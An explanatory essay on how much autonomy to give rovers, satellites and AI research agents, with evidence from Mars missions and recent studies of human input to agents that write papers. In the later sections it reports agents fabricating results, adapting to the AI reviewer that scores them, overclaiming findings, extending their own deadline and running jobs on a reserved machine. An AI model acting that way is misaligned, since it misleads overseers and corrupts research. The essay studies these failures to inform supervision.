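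A badly aimed laser could do more damage, since the beam can pit titanium and sunlight can harm the instrument, so AEGIS checks the positions of the Sun and the rover's arm and suspension before it selects a target. Separate protections on the rover check AEGIS's commands again. By May 2026, after 293 targets on Perseverance, AEGIS had never triggered these protections.

In another mode, people choose the target and AEGIS only corrects the aim. The instrument's aim is typically uncertain by about two milliradians, or 6 mm at three metres, which is enough to miss a thin mineral vein. AEGIS finds the vein in a close-up picture and adjusts the aim.

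AEGIS has also contributed to discoveries, though scientists had to recognise them. On Curiosity's sol 1612, one of its targets gave the highest chlorine reading ChemCam had ever recorded. On Perseverance's sol 910, another gave SuperCam's first detection of silica-rich material from an ancient hot-water system in Jezero Crater. AEGIS ranks rocks by how they look and doesn't interpret the laser's readings, so it couldn't tell that these were unusual. Ordinary readings can be useful too. At one site, AEGIS's targets showed that the rocks lacked the chemistry the team wanted, so the team drove on without taking the time to sample them.

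### Events that end before anyone can answer

Unlike a rock, an eruption may be over before a team agrees on a plan to observe it. In 2003 JPL installed software on the Earth Observing-1 satellite to look for events such as eruptions and floods in the satellite's images and order follow-up pictures. On 7 May 2004 the software detected heat from a lava lake on Mount Erebus in Antarctica and scheduled another look several hours later. Scientists who later examined the data confirmed the detection, according to NASA Earth Observatory.

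Signals reach a satellite in low orbit almost instantly, so the delay the software removed was organisational. JPL's *How A.I. Captured a Volcano's Changing Lava Lake* (2017) reports that redirecting the satellite took weeks when scientists and operators had to coordinate, and a few hours with the software. In January 2017 a fissure 3 km long opened at the Erta Ale volcano in Ethiopia. Another satellite detected the change and alerted the system, which scheduled its own observation and had pictures of the eruption before volcanologists needed them.

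With dynamic targeting, a newer JPL method, a satellite has to choose what to observe within a single pass. In the method's first flight test in July 2025, a satellite tilted forward to photograph the ground about 500 km ahead. Its software identified the clouds and chose a clear area, and the satellite tilted back to photograph that area from above. The whole sequence takes 60 to 90 seconds, according to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025). To make that choice, a person would have to receive the first picture, study it and send back an instruction in that time.

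Clouds can block such satellites' view up to two-thirds of the time, so avoiding them is worthwhile. The judgement is also easy, because clouds are familiar and a mistake wastes only one picture. JPL left the search for storms, fires and eruptions to later tests.

### A rover that weighed hypotheses

Software can recognise a rock, a hot spot or a cloud in a single image, but working out how a landscape formed takes many observations and a way to combine them. Noe Dobrea, Banks and colleagues gave a rover called Zoë this task at two sites in Arizona and, a year later, at one in Utah (*Rover Science Autonomy in Planetary Exploration*, 2025).

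Scientists first used aerial data to divide each site into units of similar-looking ground, then gave Zoë a "hypothesis map" with the relative probability of six possible origins for each unit. The origins included sediment from rivers, lakes or seas, alteration by hot water, weathering, and formation from magma. As Zoë drove, it measured the light reflected from the ground and compared the spectrum with a library to identify minerals. It then updated the probabilities using a table of which origins could produce each mineral. Next, it drove to the most uncertain spot within 50 metres, where the most origins were still possible, and measured again.

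The updating relied on Bayes' rule. For two possible origins, A and B, the rule is

new odds of A over B = old odds × P(mineral | A) / P(mineral | B)

Suppose a mineral is three times as likely to occur in lake sediment as in rock altered by hot water. If the two origins seemed equally likely before the find, finding the mineral makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of the lake. A mineral that is equally likely to occur in both leaves the odds unchanged.

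Noe Dobrea and colleagues compared three ways of exploring each site:

- **Human-directed.** Five scientists, working remotely, chose every stop. They spent hours analysing the data and could request more measurements before sending Zoë on.
- **Rover-directed.** Zoë chose its own stops between a start and finish that people had set. At each stop it touched its instruments to a fixed point 20 cm in front of it, so it chose where to stop but not which rock to touch.
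- **Astronauts with a rover.** Planetary scientists played astronauts. In Arizona one of them could redirect the rover at any time. In Utah two of them explored separately while Zoë followed its own route, and they planned to meet it at a few places to analyse their samples.

The researchers used distance and stops per hour to measure efficiency, and the rate of data collection to measure scientific yield. These are the hourly figures from Utah, including a short extra trial in which Zoë could search up to 100 metres away:

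| Per hour | Human-directed | Rover-directed, 50 m | Rover-directed, 100 m | Rover working with astronauts | Astronauts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (km) | 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| Stops | 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Spectra from the mast | 12.4 | 42.9 | 92.7 | 18.5 | – |
| Images | 11.5 | 42.0 | 63.2 | 9.8 | 13.6 |
| Samples collected | – | – | – | – | 1.9 |
| Total hours | 20.9 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 12.5 | 18.1 |

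Without people choosing the stops, Zoë made nine times as many stops per hour, took about three and a half times as many spectra, and covered 48% more ground per hour. Noe Dobrea and colleagues write that the distance roughly doubled, but this is true only of the 100-metre trial, which also left out several close-up measurements. They had intended the number of stops to be the same under human and rover direction, but the hourly rates imply about 10 under human direction and 41 under rover direction, so Zoë wasn't simply doing the same survey faster.

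The extra data did not change the conclusion about the site's origin, because the probabilities settled within 10 to 20 measurements. Noe Dobrea and colleagues argue that more data makes an unexpected discovery more likely. This is plausible, but they don't report one from the tests.

Neither the scientists nor Zoë clearly interpreted the Utah site better. Zoë was more specific about how the sediment was deposited, and the scientists gave a fuller account of how it was later altered. A geologist who surveyed the site independently concluded that rivers and lakes had laid down the sediment, and that mild metamorphism and soil formation had later altered some of it. Zoë's final map showed sediment from rivers, lakes or seas as the likeliest origin of almost every unit the rover visited. The scientists identified sediment altered by hot water and then by mild metamorphism, but didn't say how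 it had been deposited.

The format of Zoë's map may explain part of this difference. The map showed the origins as alternatives, so it could not show that one process had followed another. Where later processes had altered the sediment, the map gave some probability to several origins, and people had to infer that this mixture meant a sequence of events.

### The kaolinite error

Zoë's most instructive failure was in Arizona, where it repeatedly found kaolinite, a clay mineral, and wrongly counted it as evidence of hot water. The researchers had shortened Zoë's table of minerals because a longer one took too much computing time. The shortened table linked kaolinite to hot water but not to soil formation, which can also produce it.

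Repeated measurements make this kind of error worse. Suppose a mineral is equally likely under two origins, but the table lists it as four times as likely under one of them. If the rover counts each find as independent evidence, three finds turn even odds into 64 to 1, even though the mineral does not help distinguish the two origins.

Zoë was designed to report minerals that didn't fit the map, so that the scientists could revise the hypotheses. But kaolinite was in the table, so nothing appeared to be wrong. Detecting the error required someone who knew about kaolinite from a source other than the table.

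In Arizona, Zoë sent its data to the scientists at every stop, and they could ask for further measurements. This slowed the rover so much that the researchers couldn't test its autonomy properly. The error would have appeared in the updated hypothesis map, but the scientists did not look at the map at each stop. Noe Dobrea and colleagues conclude that one more round of review and updating would have exposed the problem.

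In Utah, the researchers gave Zoë a larger table and changed when people stepped in. The rover worked through the day without interruption, then sent its data and its updated map. The scientists compared the two and could correct the map before the next day's work. This kept most of the rover's speed and focused human attention on the assumptions behind all its later choices. Because the researchers changed the table and the schedule together, the tests can't show how much the daily review alone contributed.

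### What the astronauts added

The people playing astronauts in Utah could climb to places Zoë couldn't reach, dig trenches, follow a layer of rock across the site and judge whether a detour was worth the time. Zoë broke down for long periods during this test, and a member of the rover team had to stand in for it at some of the meetings. The astronauts were able to keep exploring because their route didn't depend on the rover's, but this arrangement also meant they couldn't redirect the rover.

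Noe Dobrea and colleagues judged that this arrangement produced the most science. Their evidence is mainly the additional ground covered, images and samples, as they didn't score its geological conclusions separately. The same scientists also took part in all three arrangements, and had already studied the site twice when the astronauts set out. The comparison between human and rover direction is cleaner because the scientists fixed Zoë's initial map before either test began, though the hourly figures come from a single site.

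The researchers suggest combining the arrangements in sequence. Scientists would build a hypothesis map from orbital data, a rover would use it to explore, and astronauts would then visit the places that raised the best questions.

### What people have kept for themselves

Scientists have delegated judgements whose criteria they could write down beforehand. They could describe a pale outcrop, a hot spot or a cloud, and list the origins of a mineral. Software applied the criteria when people were out of contact or too slow, and a single mistake usually did little harm. The criteria could still be wrong, as they were in the kaolinite error.

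Even when its criteria can be written down, a decision may not be worth delegating to a spacecraft. Some criteria for a landing site, such as the slope of the ground, are easy to specify. But people choose the site once, before launch, with plenty of time to debate it, and they can't reverse the choice after the landing. Software can help them compare sites, but letting the spacecraft decide would add little.

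People also decide which samples Perseverance seals for a possible return to Earth. The rover has a limited number of tubes, so each sample takes the place of another that might have been more useful. A sample's value depends on what the collection already contains and what laboratories may want to test years later. AEGIS can supply evidence for this decision, as it did when the team moved on without drilling, but it ranks rocks by appearance, which is only a small part of the question. JPL plans a similar division of work between scientists and newer AI. Starlust's *NASA's Perseverance rover successfully completes first AI-directed drive on Mars* quotes Vandi Verma, a JPL roboticist, who expects the AI to "flag interesting surface features for our science team".

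Judging whether a rock contains evidence of life is harder, and people on Earth couldn't do it for Cheyava Falls either. The rock is a mudstone from an ancient river valley that once fed into Jezero Crater. *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues, 2025) reports that it contains organic carbon, dark specks 0.1 to 0.2 mm across (which the team nicknamed "poppy seeds"), and rings a few millimetres wide with dark rims and pale centres. Stony Brook Medicine's *Martian Mudstone Evidence from the Perseverance Rover Is a Potential Biosignature* (2025) describes the specks and rings as potential biosignatures, meaning features that living things may have produced.

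The markings are rich in iron, phosphorus and sulphur. Hurowitz and colleagues think the minerals are probably vivianite, an iron phosphate, and greigite, an iron sulphide. They infer that the minerals formed at low temperature after the mud had settled, in reactions that involved the organic carbon. Microbes can drive reactions like these on Earth, but the reactions can also happen without life.

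Part of the difficulty is the rover's instruments, which would have limited a more intelligent rover too. Its X-ray instrument can identify a mineral by its crystal structure only if the crystals are larger than about 40 to 60 micrometres, and those in the specks are smaller. The researchers therefore had to infer vivianite from other clues, such as colour and a ratio of about three iron atoms to two of phosphorus.

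The other difficulty is that nobody knows how to weigh the evidence. Bayes' rule applies here as it did in Utah:

new odds of life = old odds × P(markings | life) / P(markings | no life)

Zoë's table drew on a long record of which minerals form in which settings on Earth. Scientists have no comparable record for Mars, so they can't say how often its ordinary chemistry would produce such markings in mud that contains organic carbon. They could program a rover to recognise the markings and stop beside them, but it would still lack a reliable value for the denominator of that fraction.

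Perseverance drilled its core, named Sapphire Canyon, from the rock in July 2024. The study appeared in September 2025 after months of review, and the origin of the minerals, organic matter and textures was still uncertain. The study concluded that finding it would require sensitive instruments on Earth.

In June 2026 scientists reported that further measurements on Mars had detected organic matter hundreds of times in two mudstones. This is the most robust evidence of organic matter yet from Jezero Crater, according to Gohd (2026), in *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars*. The molecules could still have come from life or from ordinary chemistry. Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, reports that scientists need samples returned to Earth to tell which, and the Sapphire Canyon sample is still on Mars.

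## How far does the experience with rovers apply to AI research agents?

An AI research agent may run in the same building as its supervisor, so it has no radio delay. According to *Space AI*, space agencies gave their machines more autonomy to make up for communication delay, limited contact windows and the limits of human attention. Only the communication delay is peculiar to space, and Curiosity lost far more time to its team's working hours than to signal delay. People who supervise AI agents are also unavailable when they are asleep, in meetings or off for the weekend.

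### Waiting and working

AI agents work much faster than people can answer them. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 train a small language model for 104 hours without research advice. Each agent had a server with eight GPUs, the processors used for such training. Half of the agents' turns, each a step of reasoning or a command, took four seconds or less.

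Code review gives a rough idea of how long people take to respond. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median time for software projects to accept code changes from agents rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026. In two large AI software projects, the recent medians for all changes were 0.6 days and one day, and a tenth of changes took more than two weeks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). These times include revisions as well as waiting. If a reviewer takes two and a half hours to answer, an agent working at four seconds a turn could take 2,250 turns in the meantime.

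Gaines and colleagues classified 67 of Curiosity's sols. The rover advanced its campaigns on 35 of them and lost 15 directly to waiting for people, or 0.43 sols of waiting for each productive sol.

The four AI agents never waited for human approval, but the formula *T* + *nL* can be used to estimate how much time approvals would have added. The agents ran 500 jobs, an average of 125 each. The table assumes that every answer takes two and a half hours and that the agent does nothing else while it waits.

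| Case | Working time | Waiting for people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, three campaigns | 35 sols | 15 sols | 0.43 |
| AI agent, no approvals (the actual run) | 104 hours | 0 | 0 |
| AI agent, three checkpoints | 104 hours | 7.5 hours | 0.07 |
| AI agent, approval of every job | 104 hours | 312.5 hours | 3.0 |

Working time here includes the rover's nights and the agent's training runs. The last row is an upper limit, because these agents ran several jobs at once and could have continued some while others awaited approval.

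An AI agent can therefore lose far more or far less time waiting for people than Curiosity did, depending on how often it has to ask. Users can choose how often it asks, and Liu and colleagues offer seven settings for a single system. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that studied copper-zinc catalysts for about two weeks. It made 13,679 tool calls, and people intervened 16 times, counting the original assignment. Nine of these interventions were decisions about the project's direction, such as whether to extend the study to zinc-rich alloys. Waiting two and a half hours for each decision would take less than a day in total, but waiting a day for each would take up most of the two weeks.

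AI agents also spend much of their time waiting for their own experiments. The four agents worked 9% of the time and waited for jobs 87% of the time. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), training and grading took 35–95% of the time in research runs. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week project in which queueing and training took about 90% of the time, while a person spent one or two hours a day overseeing it during active phases.

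An agent's wait for a training run resembles the Martian night, when Curiosity's team makes its plans, except that the team has its data before the night begins. The training run produces its final result at the end of the wait, so a reviewer can use the wait only to assess plans that don't depend on that result. Curiosity's scientists similarly start outlining the next plan a day early, and they may have to start again if new data changes the plan's direction.

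### Differences that favour delegation

Unlike a rover, which is unique and expensive, an AI run is usually cheap to repeat. Curiosity cost $2.5 billion, more than 200,000 times the roughly $11,800 spent on the campaign with four AI agents. When the computing provider took back three of the campaign's four servers, the agents resumed on new ones from saved records and lost 23 hours of GPU time, worth about $80. When mistakes cost this little to undo, an agent can make many before waiting for human approval becomes worthwhile. This doesn't apply to actions that a restart can't undo, such as sending an email, using up a rare sample or publishing a false result.

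Much of the astronauts' advantage was also physical. Crawford cites a NASA survey in which several dozen scientists and engineers compared people with robots on 18 sets of skills and clearly favoured people. But hands, a car and a return trip don't help someone review a computer simulation. We can therefore infer very little about the value of supervising an AI agent from the finding that geologists on foot were about 50 times as efficient as a rover team, except perhaps in a laboratory, where someone has to handle materials.

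The field tests in which a person played the rover are more relevant. Even with a person in place of the machine, the remote team nearly missed rocks that the geologists on foot noticed almost at once, partly because the team had too little time to think. A supervisor who gets ten minutes with an agent's report is in much the same position as that team.

An AI agent may also know more about a subject than the person supervising it, which was never true of a rover. The model that the four agents trained matched the average score of the developer's own version. Zhou and colleagues say that earlier versions of their system, which required approval for each experiment, constrained stronger agents more than they helped them. A less knowledgeable reviewer may reject a good idea or approve a bad one without understanding it, which is a reason to leave technical choices to the agent. But a supervisor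 doesn't need to know more than the agent to ask a useful question, such as whether the answers in the training data are correct. The four agents rarely checked this, though they carefully checked the data's format and difficulty.

### Differences that favour human involvement

Rover autonomy is narrow, and engineers test it for years. Perseverance's path planner can only choose among short paths that pass a safety test. By contrast, about 8,600 of the catalyst agent's tool calls were shell commands, which can do almost anything the computer account allows, so nobody can list all the possible results in advance.

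General agents also fail in ways that few people would think to test for. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents completed five research projects without human advice. In three of them, after software condensed the agent's conversation to save space, the agent mistook a message it had already answered for a new one. It then extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. The error was harmless, but a similar mistake about a spending limit might do harm.

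JPL has given general-purpose AI less freedom than its specialised software. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) contrasts AEGIS, which picks targets on Mars by itself, with Claude, which planned drives that engineers checked on Earth. The same survey describes KnowNo, a method by which a robot asks for help whenever more than one next step remains plausible. KnowNo's reliability is guaranteed only in situations like those used to calibrate it, and an agent doing open-ended research is likely to encounter others.

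A rover also wouldn't invent a reading to complete a task, though it can send a faulty measurement or, like Zoë, misinterpret a mineral. Emami and colleagues write that AI agents tend to fabricate data or results when a task is demanding, and they saw this in their own experiment. In the largest group of systems they reviewed, people set the question and then judge only the finished output, whereas Mars scientists examine the rover's images and measurements themselves. An AI agent's supervisor therefore has more to check than a rover team, and should check the underlying records as well as the report.

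Even an honest agent can draw conclusions that its data doesn't support. The catalyst agent drafted a paper whose main claim was that the shape of a copper surface reverses the effect of a molecule called formate. But the two surfaces it compared also had different amounts of formate on them. A second AI agent, acting as auditor, noticed this, and calculations with matched amounts refuted the claim. An independent check therefore doesn't always require a person.

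Copying agents creates two further problems. First, agreement between copies is weak evidence that they are right. The four agents were copies of one model, and within an hour all of them had built on the same public collection of training data. Second, the number of supervisors doesn't grow with the number of agents. More than 150 people trained for a single software change on Perseverance, while one researcher may have to supervise many agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that human review teams are small compared with the activity they oversee and can't grow quickly, so a surge of warnings could make their responses too slow to be useful. People supervising many agents therefore need to choose carefully which decisions reach them.

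### Five predictions

The space record can suggest how to divide decisions between people and AI agents, but it can't settle the question. Engineers delegated the decisions they already trusted software to make, and seldom tested what would happen if they delegated others. The following predictions are therefore hypotheses, each of which evidence about AI agents could refute.

1. *People can delegate fast, local and reversible choices first.* Rovers began by steering around rocks and aiming instruments, where a mistake usually cost a short delay or a less useful measurement. The equivalents for an AI agent are restarting a crashed job or choosing the settings for a trial run. The prediction would be wrong if human approval of such choices clearly improved the final results, even after allowing for the time it took. This could happen if the choices only looked local, for instance if a small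 change to a setting silently invalidated every later experiment.

2. *People add most when something unexpected appears.* Curiosity's team turned back for a surprising silica reading, and Harrison Schmitt devised a test for orange soil on the spot. An AI agent has read far more widely than any rover's software, so this prediction may not hold for it. A good test would put anomalies into some projects and leave others routine. It would count against the prediction if human help improved both kinds equally, or if agents working alone noticed and pursued the anomalies as well as experts did.

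3. *Choosing the goal stays human longest.* People still choose where Mars rovers go and what they look for. This is the weakest inference of the five, because no mission has let a rover choose its own purpose and compared the results. It also combines a prediction about authority with one about ability. Research organisations could refute the first by letting agents set the goals while people still approved the methods. Evidence against the second would be agents choosing questions that experts, unaware of who had chosen them, rated above those of good scientists, especially if the answers later proved more valuable.

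4. *Waiting costs more than the review itself.* If a reviewer reads for 15 minutes but answers after two and a half hours, 90% of the delay is waiting. The cost in money depends on what the agent keeps reserved. At the rental price that Zhou and colleagues use, an idle server with eight GPUs costs about $70 over those two and a half hours. An agent that releases its server costs almost nothing while it waits, unlike a rover, which keeps ageing. Records of projects could contradict the prediction by showing that reviewers answered promptly but needed hours to understand each report, or that agents did enough other useful work during the wait to finish just as soon.

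5. *Limits set in advance do better than approval of each step.* Curiosity covered 91.7% of its planned distance under limits that its drivers had set before each drive. An AI agent's limits might include a spending cap, a computer without network access, or a scoring program it can't change. To test this prediction, researchers could give two groups of supervisors the same tasks and the same number of hours, with one group setting limits and the other approving steps. Better or safer research from the second group would count against it. So would agents that obeyed every limit and still caused serious harm in ways nobody had foreseen, which is a greater danger with a general agent than with a rover whose wheels can slip by a measurable amount.

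## Does human input improve the work of AI research agents?

The fullest test so far used AutoResearchClaw, the agent that turns a topic into a finished paper in 23 stages. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues reported running it once on each of ten machine learning topics under seven arrangements, for a total of 70 runs. The arrangements differed in the stages at which the agent received outside input. Each paper received an automated score from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counted as acceptance.

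| Arrangement | Stages with input | Interventions | Valid runs | Mean quality | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | None | 0 | 8 of 10 | 4.03 | 25.0% |
| Three checkpoints | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 3 | 10 of 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% |
| Six targeted stages | Those three, plus hypotheses, analysis of results and first draft | 6 | 8 of 10 | 7.27 | 87.5% |
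| Phase boundaries | Eight stages | 8 | 7 of 10 | 4.86 | 42.9% |
| Every stage | All 23 | 23 | 10 of 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% |
| Early only | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 3 | 8 of 10 | 4.28 | 37.5% |
| Late only | Analysis of results, first draft, final quality check | 3 | 6 of 10 | 5.08 | 50.0% |

The last two columns cover only valid runs, meaning those that ended in a complete paper. Without any human input, the papers averaged 4.03. Input at six chosen stages raised the average to 7.27, and seven of the eight papers passed. When a human had to approve every stage, the average was only 5.19, with almost four times as many interventions. Liu and colleagues conclude that help at a few important points works better than either full autonomy or constant supervision.

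### What early and late input repaired

Early input made the experiments feasible. For one topic, the agent had planned to test 240 combinations of conditions, more than it could manage. The input cut these to 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. But early input alone raised the average by only 0.25 points, because the agent could still draw conclusions that its results didn't support.

An automatic step can do part of this job. *HLER*, the system for empirical economics, inspects a dataset before it proposes research questions. Two researchers judged 69 of its 79 questions feasible (87%). When the same model was given only the dataset's name and a broad subject, 34 of its 82 questions were feasible (41%). The infeasible ones often used variables that the dataset lacked. The largest gain in feasibility came from showing the agent its data, before a person chose among the questions.

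Late human input led AutoResearchClaw to draw conclusions that matched its measurements and to state its papers' limitations. This arrangement produced some of the best individual papers, but four of its ten runs produced no paper. Advice on a draft can't supply missing measurements, and the agent doesn't write a paper without them. It stopped for this reason in 11 of the 13 invalid runs across the study.

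Early input alone added 0.25 points and late input alone added 1.05, so the two would add 1.30 if their effects summed. Together they added 3.24. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a good paper needs both a workable experiment and honest conclusions, so fixing one is of limited use while the other is still broken. This is plausible, though luck may also have contributed.

In a larger comparison, human input seemed to help most with interpretation. Two AI reviewers graded only the code, experiments and analysis on 25 topics, using a scale from 0 to 1. Input at the six stages raised the overall score by 9%, from 0.596 to 0.648. Nearly four-fifths of that gain came from better analysis, while the score for running the experiments rose only from 0.562 to 0.578. The overall gain was far smaller than the 80% gain in the scores for finished papers.

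### How well the result holds up

Liu and colleagues wrote the interventions in advance and used no live people, so the advice arrived instantly and never came from a tired or distracted expert. The result therefore estimates the value of good, well-timed advice. A real supervisor might give worse advice, or better advice after seeing something the script didn't anticipate. In a cross-validation study that went wrong without guidance, the scripted advice was to check for exactly the problem that had occurred. If the scriptwriter already knew about that failure, the comparison overstates the benefit of human help.

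The poor result for approving every stage is also hard to explain. Liu and colleagues say each arrangement received the same input at the stages it covered. The agent should therefore have had the same six pieces of advice under full approval, along with other messages that mostly told it to continue. The researchers suggest these empty approvals added noise, but it isn't obvious why they would lower a paper's score by two points. With real people, needless approvals would take time and attention, which the experiment didn't measure.

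Luck is another possible explanation. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues ran the unguided agent three times on each topic and kept the best paper. These papers averaged 5.62, higher than papers from runs where a human approved every stage. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three runs is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The rise from 4.03 to 5.62 implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.9 points between runs on the same topic.

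By this rough estimate, the difference between two averages of eight papers has a standard error of about 0.95. The 3.24-point gap between human input at six targeted stages and no input is more than three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2.08-point gap between input at six stages and input at every stage is only a little over twice the standard error. The other six arrangements are all within 1.2 points of each other, so their order is little evidence of real differences between them.

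The number of valid runs shows the same noise. Six runs were valid with late human input, compared with eight without any. Late input starts at stage 14, after the experiments, and until then the agent works exactly as it does without help. Most invalid runs failed because they lacked usable measurements, so late input is very unlikely to have caused the difference.

Averaging only the valid runs also favours arrangements that failed often. If every missing paper gets the lowest possible score of 1, the average for human input at six targeted stages falls from 7.27 to 6.02, while the average for approval of every stage stays at 5.19. Liu and colleagues partly address this by comparing matched topics, where input at six stages scored 3.21 points higher than no input and 2.16 points higher than approval of every stage.

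The scoring is a weaker point because no panel of human experts judged the papers. In the one case Liu and colleagues describe in detail, the scores came from AutoResearchClaw's own final quality check, a stage at which the guided run also received human input. Papers with invented numbers also passed automated scoring when the researchers switched off the agent's checks.

Even the number of interventions is uncertain. The results table lists six for the targeted arrangement and 23 for approval of every stage, but the text gives 19 and 29. The higher figure for the targeted arrangement may include extra pauses that the agent triggers when it is unsure. Targeted input needed 74% fewer interventions than full approval by the table's figures, but only 34% fewer by the text's. The descriptions of the ten topics don't match either. One list consists of standard comparisons, such as feature scaling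 and random forests, but another passage mentions reinforcement learning and finance.

Despite these problems, the experiment gives fairly good evidence that sound advice on both the design and the conclusions improves the papers, at least according to an automated judge. It also shows that the number of approvals is a poor measure of how much help an agent gets. It doesn't establish that close supervision makes papers worse than lighter supervision.

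### Smaller gains elsewhere

Human reviewers had found a smaller benefit a year earlier. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can pause for a researcher's feedback after each stage. Outside reviewers gave its papers an average of 3.8 out of 10 without guidance and 4.38 with it. Automated reviewers gave the unguided papers 6.1, so switching from human to automated reviewers changed the score about four times as much as human guidance did. The agent ran on models from 2024, so newer agents may have different weaknesses and may benefit more or less from human correction.

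In *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (June 2026), PaperClaw's developers, Ye, Liu and colleagues, found that human input had almost no benefit for runs that went well. They had the AI model Claude score papers without knowing which system had produced them. They report in the text that the guided and unguided papers tied at 7.0, but the unguided paper's score is 6.5 in their table. In the table, the two papers have the same scores for soundness and experimental rigour and differ mainly in clarity, at 8.0 with human help and 7.1 without.

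One unguided run stalled after a feasibility check, and its draft, which had no results, scored 3.0. Ye and colleagues conclude that human help mainly improves the weakest runs. This makes sense, because a person can notice a stalled run and restart it without knowing much about the subject. But the guided and unguided papers were on different topics, and the 3.0 shows only how badly a stalled run can score. A proper test would have someone restart that same run and then score the result.

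AutoResearchClaw doesn't clearly show the same pattern. It had eight valid runs both with full autonomy and with human input at six targeted stages, so the higher average with human input came from better papers, not additional valid runs. Both findings could be right if PaperClaw's successful runs already contained the sound experiments and careful claims that AutoResearchClaw needed help to produce.

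### Expert-level papers without intervention

If the best agents can already do expert work alone, human help has less room to improve it. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (September 2026) reported in *ScientistTwo* that an agent working without any human intervention produced expert-level papers. Its task was to beat the methods in papers accepted at leading machine learning conferences, on 107 problems taken from those papers. The agent finds weaknesses in the existing method, tests new ideas on part of the data before using all of it, and removes components that don't help. Then it writes a paper and runs further experiments in response to an AI reviewer.

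The agent beat the human method on 86 of the 107 problems. The average gain was 25.2% and the median 7.7%, so a few large gains pull the average up. In an audit of 49 of the papers, rerunning the code reproduced every claimed score. This is good evidence that an agent can improve on published methods without further help once people have chosen the problem, the tests and the method to beat, and supplied working code.

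The claim that the papers are expert-level rests on two AI reviewers. One of them, ScholarPeer, also supplied the criticism that the agent used to revise its drafts. The other, Stanford Agentic Reviewer, played no part in the revisions. Their average ratings on the 1–10 scale, with acceptance rates in brackets, were as follows for the problems that came from spotlight papers, a select group at the ICML conference:

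| Papers | ScholarPeer | Stanford Agentic Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistTwo, first draft | 5.2 (46.9%) | 5.6 (49.0%) |
| ScientistTwo, after one round of review | 6.9 (79.6%) | 5.8 (73.5%) |
| ScientistTwo, after two rounds | 7.6 (93.9%) | 5.7 (69.4%) |
| Human spotlight papers | 6.9 (79.7%) | 6.1 (96.9%) |

Both reviewers rated the papers higher after the first round of review. After the second round, only ScholarPeer's ratings rose again, which suggests that the agent was adapting to what ScholarPeer rates highly. In the end, ScholarPeer rated the agent's papers above the human ones, while the independent reviewer rated them below.

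These ratings also leave out the 21 problems on which the agent failed. If those count as rejections, the independent reviewer accepted 62 of the agent's 107 attempts (58%), compared with 94 of the 107 human papers (88%). Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the agent doesn't yet reach spotlight level. They didn't test a version with human help, so we can't tell from the study how much an expert would have added.

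Lu and colleagues found that their AI reviewer predicted conference decisions on human papers about as well as human reviewers did. But AI reviewers disagree widely about papers written by agents. Ye and colleagues' judge gave AutoResearchClaw's published examples 4.3, while Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave four AutoResearchClaw papers 3.7 and ScholarPeer gave the same four 2.5. The seven-way experiment used different papers, so its 7.27 isn't directly comparable with these scores. Still, a difference of a point or two between studies may come entirely from the judge.

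Human reviewers assessed a paper from The Agentic Scientist, a successor to The AI Scientist. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) used a development version of the system to extend error diffusion, a way of training neural networks without the usual backpropagation. People chose the direction, the starting method and the benchmarks. They also set rules for the results so that the agent couldn't get a good score by reintroducing backpropagation. Within those rules, the agent proposed methods, ran the experiments and investigated its failures.

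The researchers then checked the code, figures and references. They corrected the agent's claim that its method "significantly exceeds" a standard one, because the two performed about equally. They removed citations that didn't support the text and cited the original work on error diffusion, which the agent had left out. Before submission they inserted 664 words and deleted 405. After the conference's reviewers commented, they inserted another 1,329 and deleted 630, mostly to clarify the science.

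The ALIFE 2026 conference accepted the paper as a talk, on recommendations of strong accept, weak accept and weak reject. Human corrections made the paper more accurate, but the reviewers never saw an unedited version, so we can't tell whether it would have passed without them. Human reviewers had earlier passed one of The AI Scientist's unedited papers, but for a workshop with lower standards.

### What people did in two long projects

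Logs of long projects show what kinds of help people actually give. In August 2026, *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* listed nine human inputs over ten weeks, during which an agent ran about a hundred experiments on the design of an image-recognition network. In November, Fei and colleagues listed 16 for MatHarness, the system that studied copper-zinc catalysts. They can be sorted by purpose:

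| Purpose of the input | Image-recognition project | Catalyst project |
|---|---|---|
| Original assignment | 1 | 1 |
| Strategic (goals, scope, tools, spending, approval of plans, stopping) | 6 | 11 |
| Technical (keeping the agent and its software running properly) | 2 | 3 |
| Corrective (changing a scientific method or claim) | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 16 |

Excluding the original assignments, humans intervened eight times in the first project and 15 times in the second, and 17 of these 23 interventions were strategic. This classification is debatable, because at least four of the catalyst project's approvals concerned which evidence to trust and could count as corrective. The image-recognition log also omits three technical repairs described in an appendix, including a block on training runs that the agent had started on a computer reserved for logging in.

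The image-recognition project suggests that strategic help can matter but can also fail. Before anyone changed the agent's direction, its first successful idea supplied 21.4 of the 26.9 percentage points it eventually gained on a standard image test. Then progress slowed. Six of the last 29 ideas in the first phase helped, by an average of only 0.17 points.

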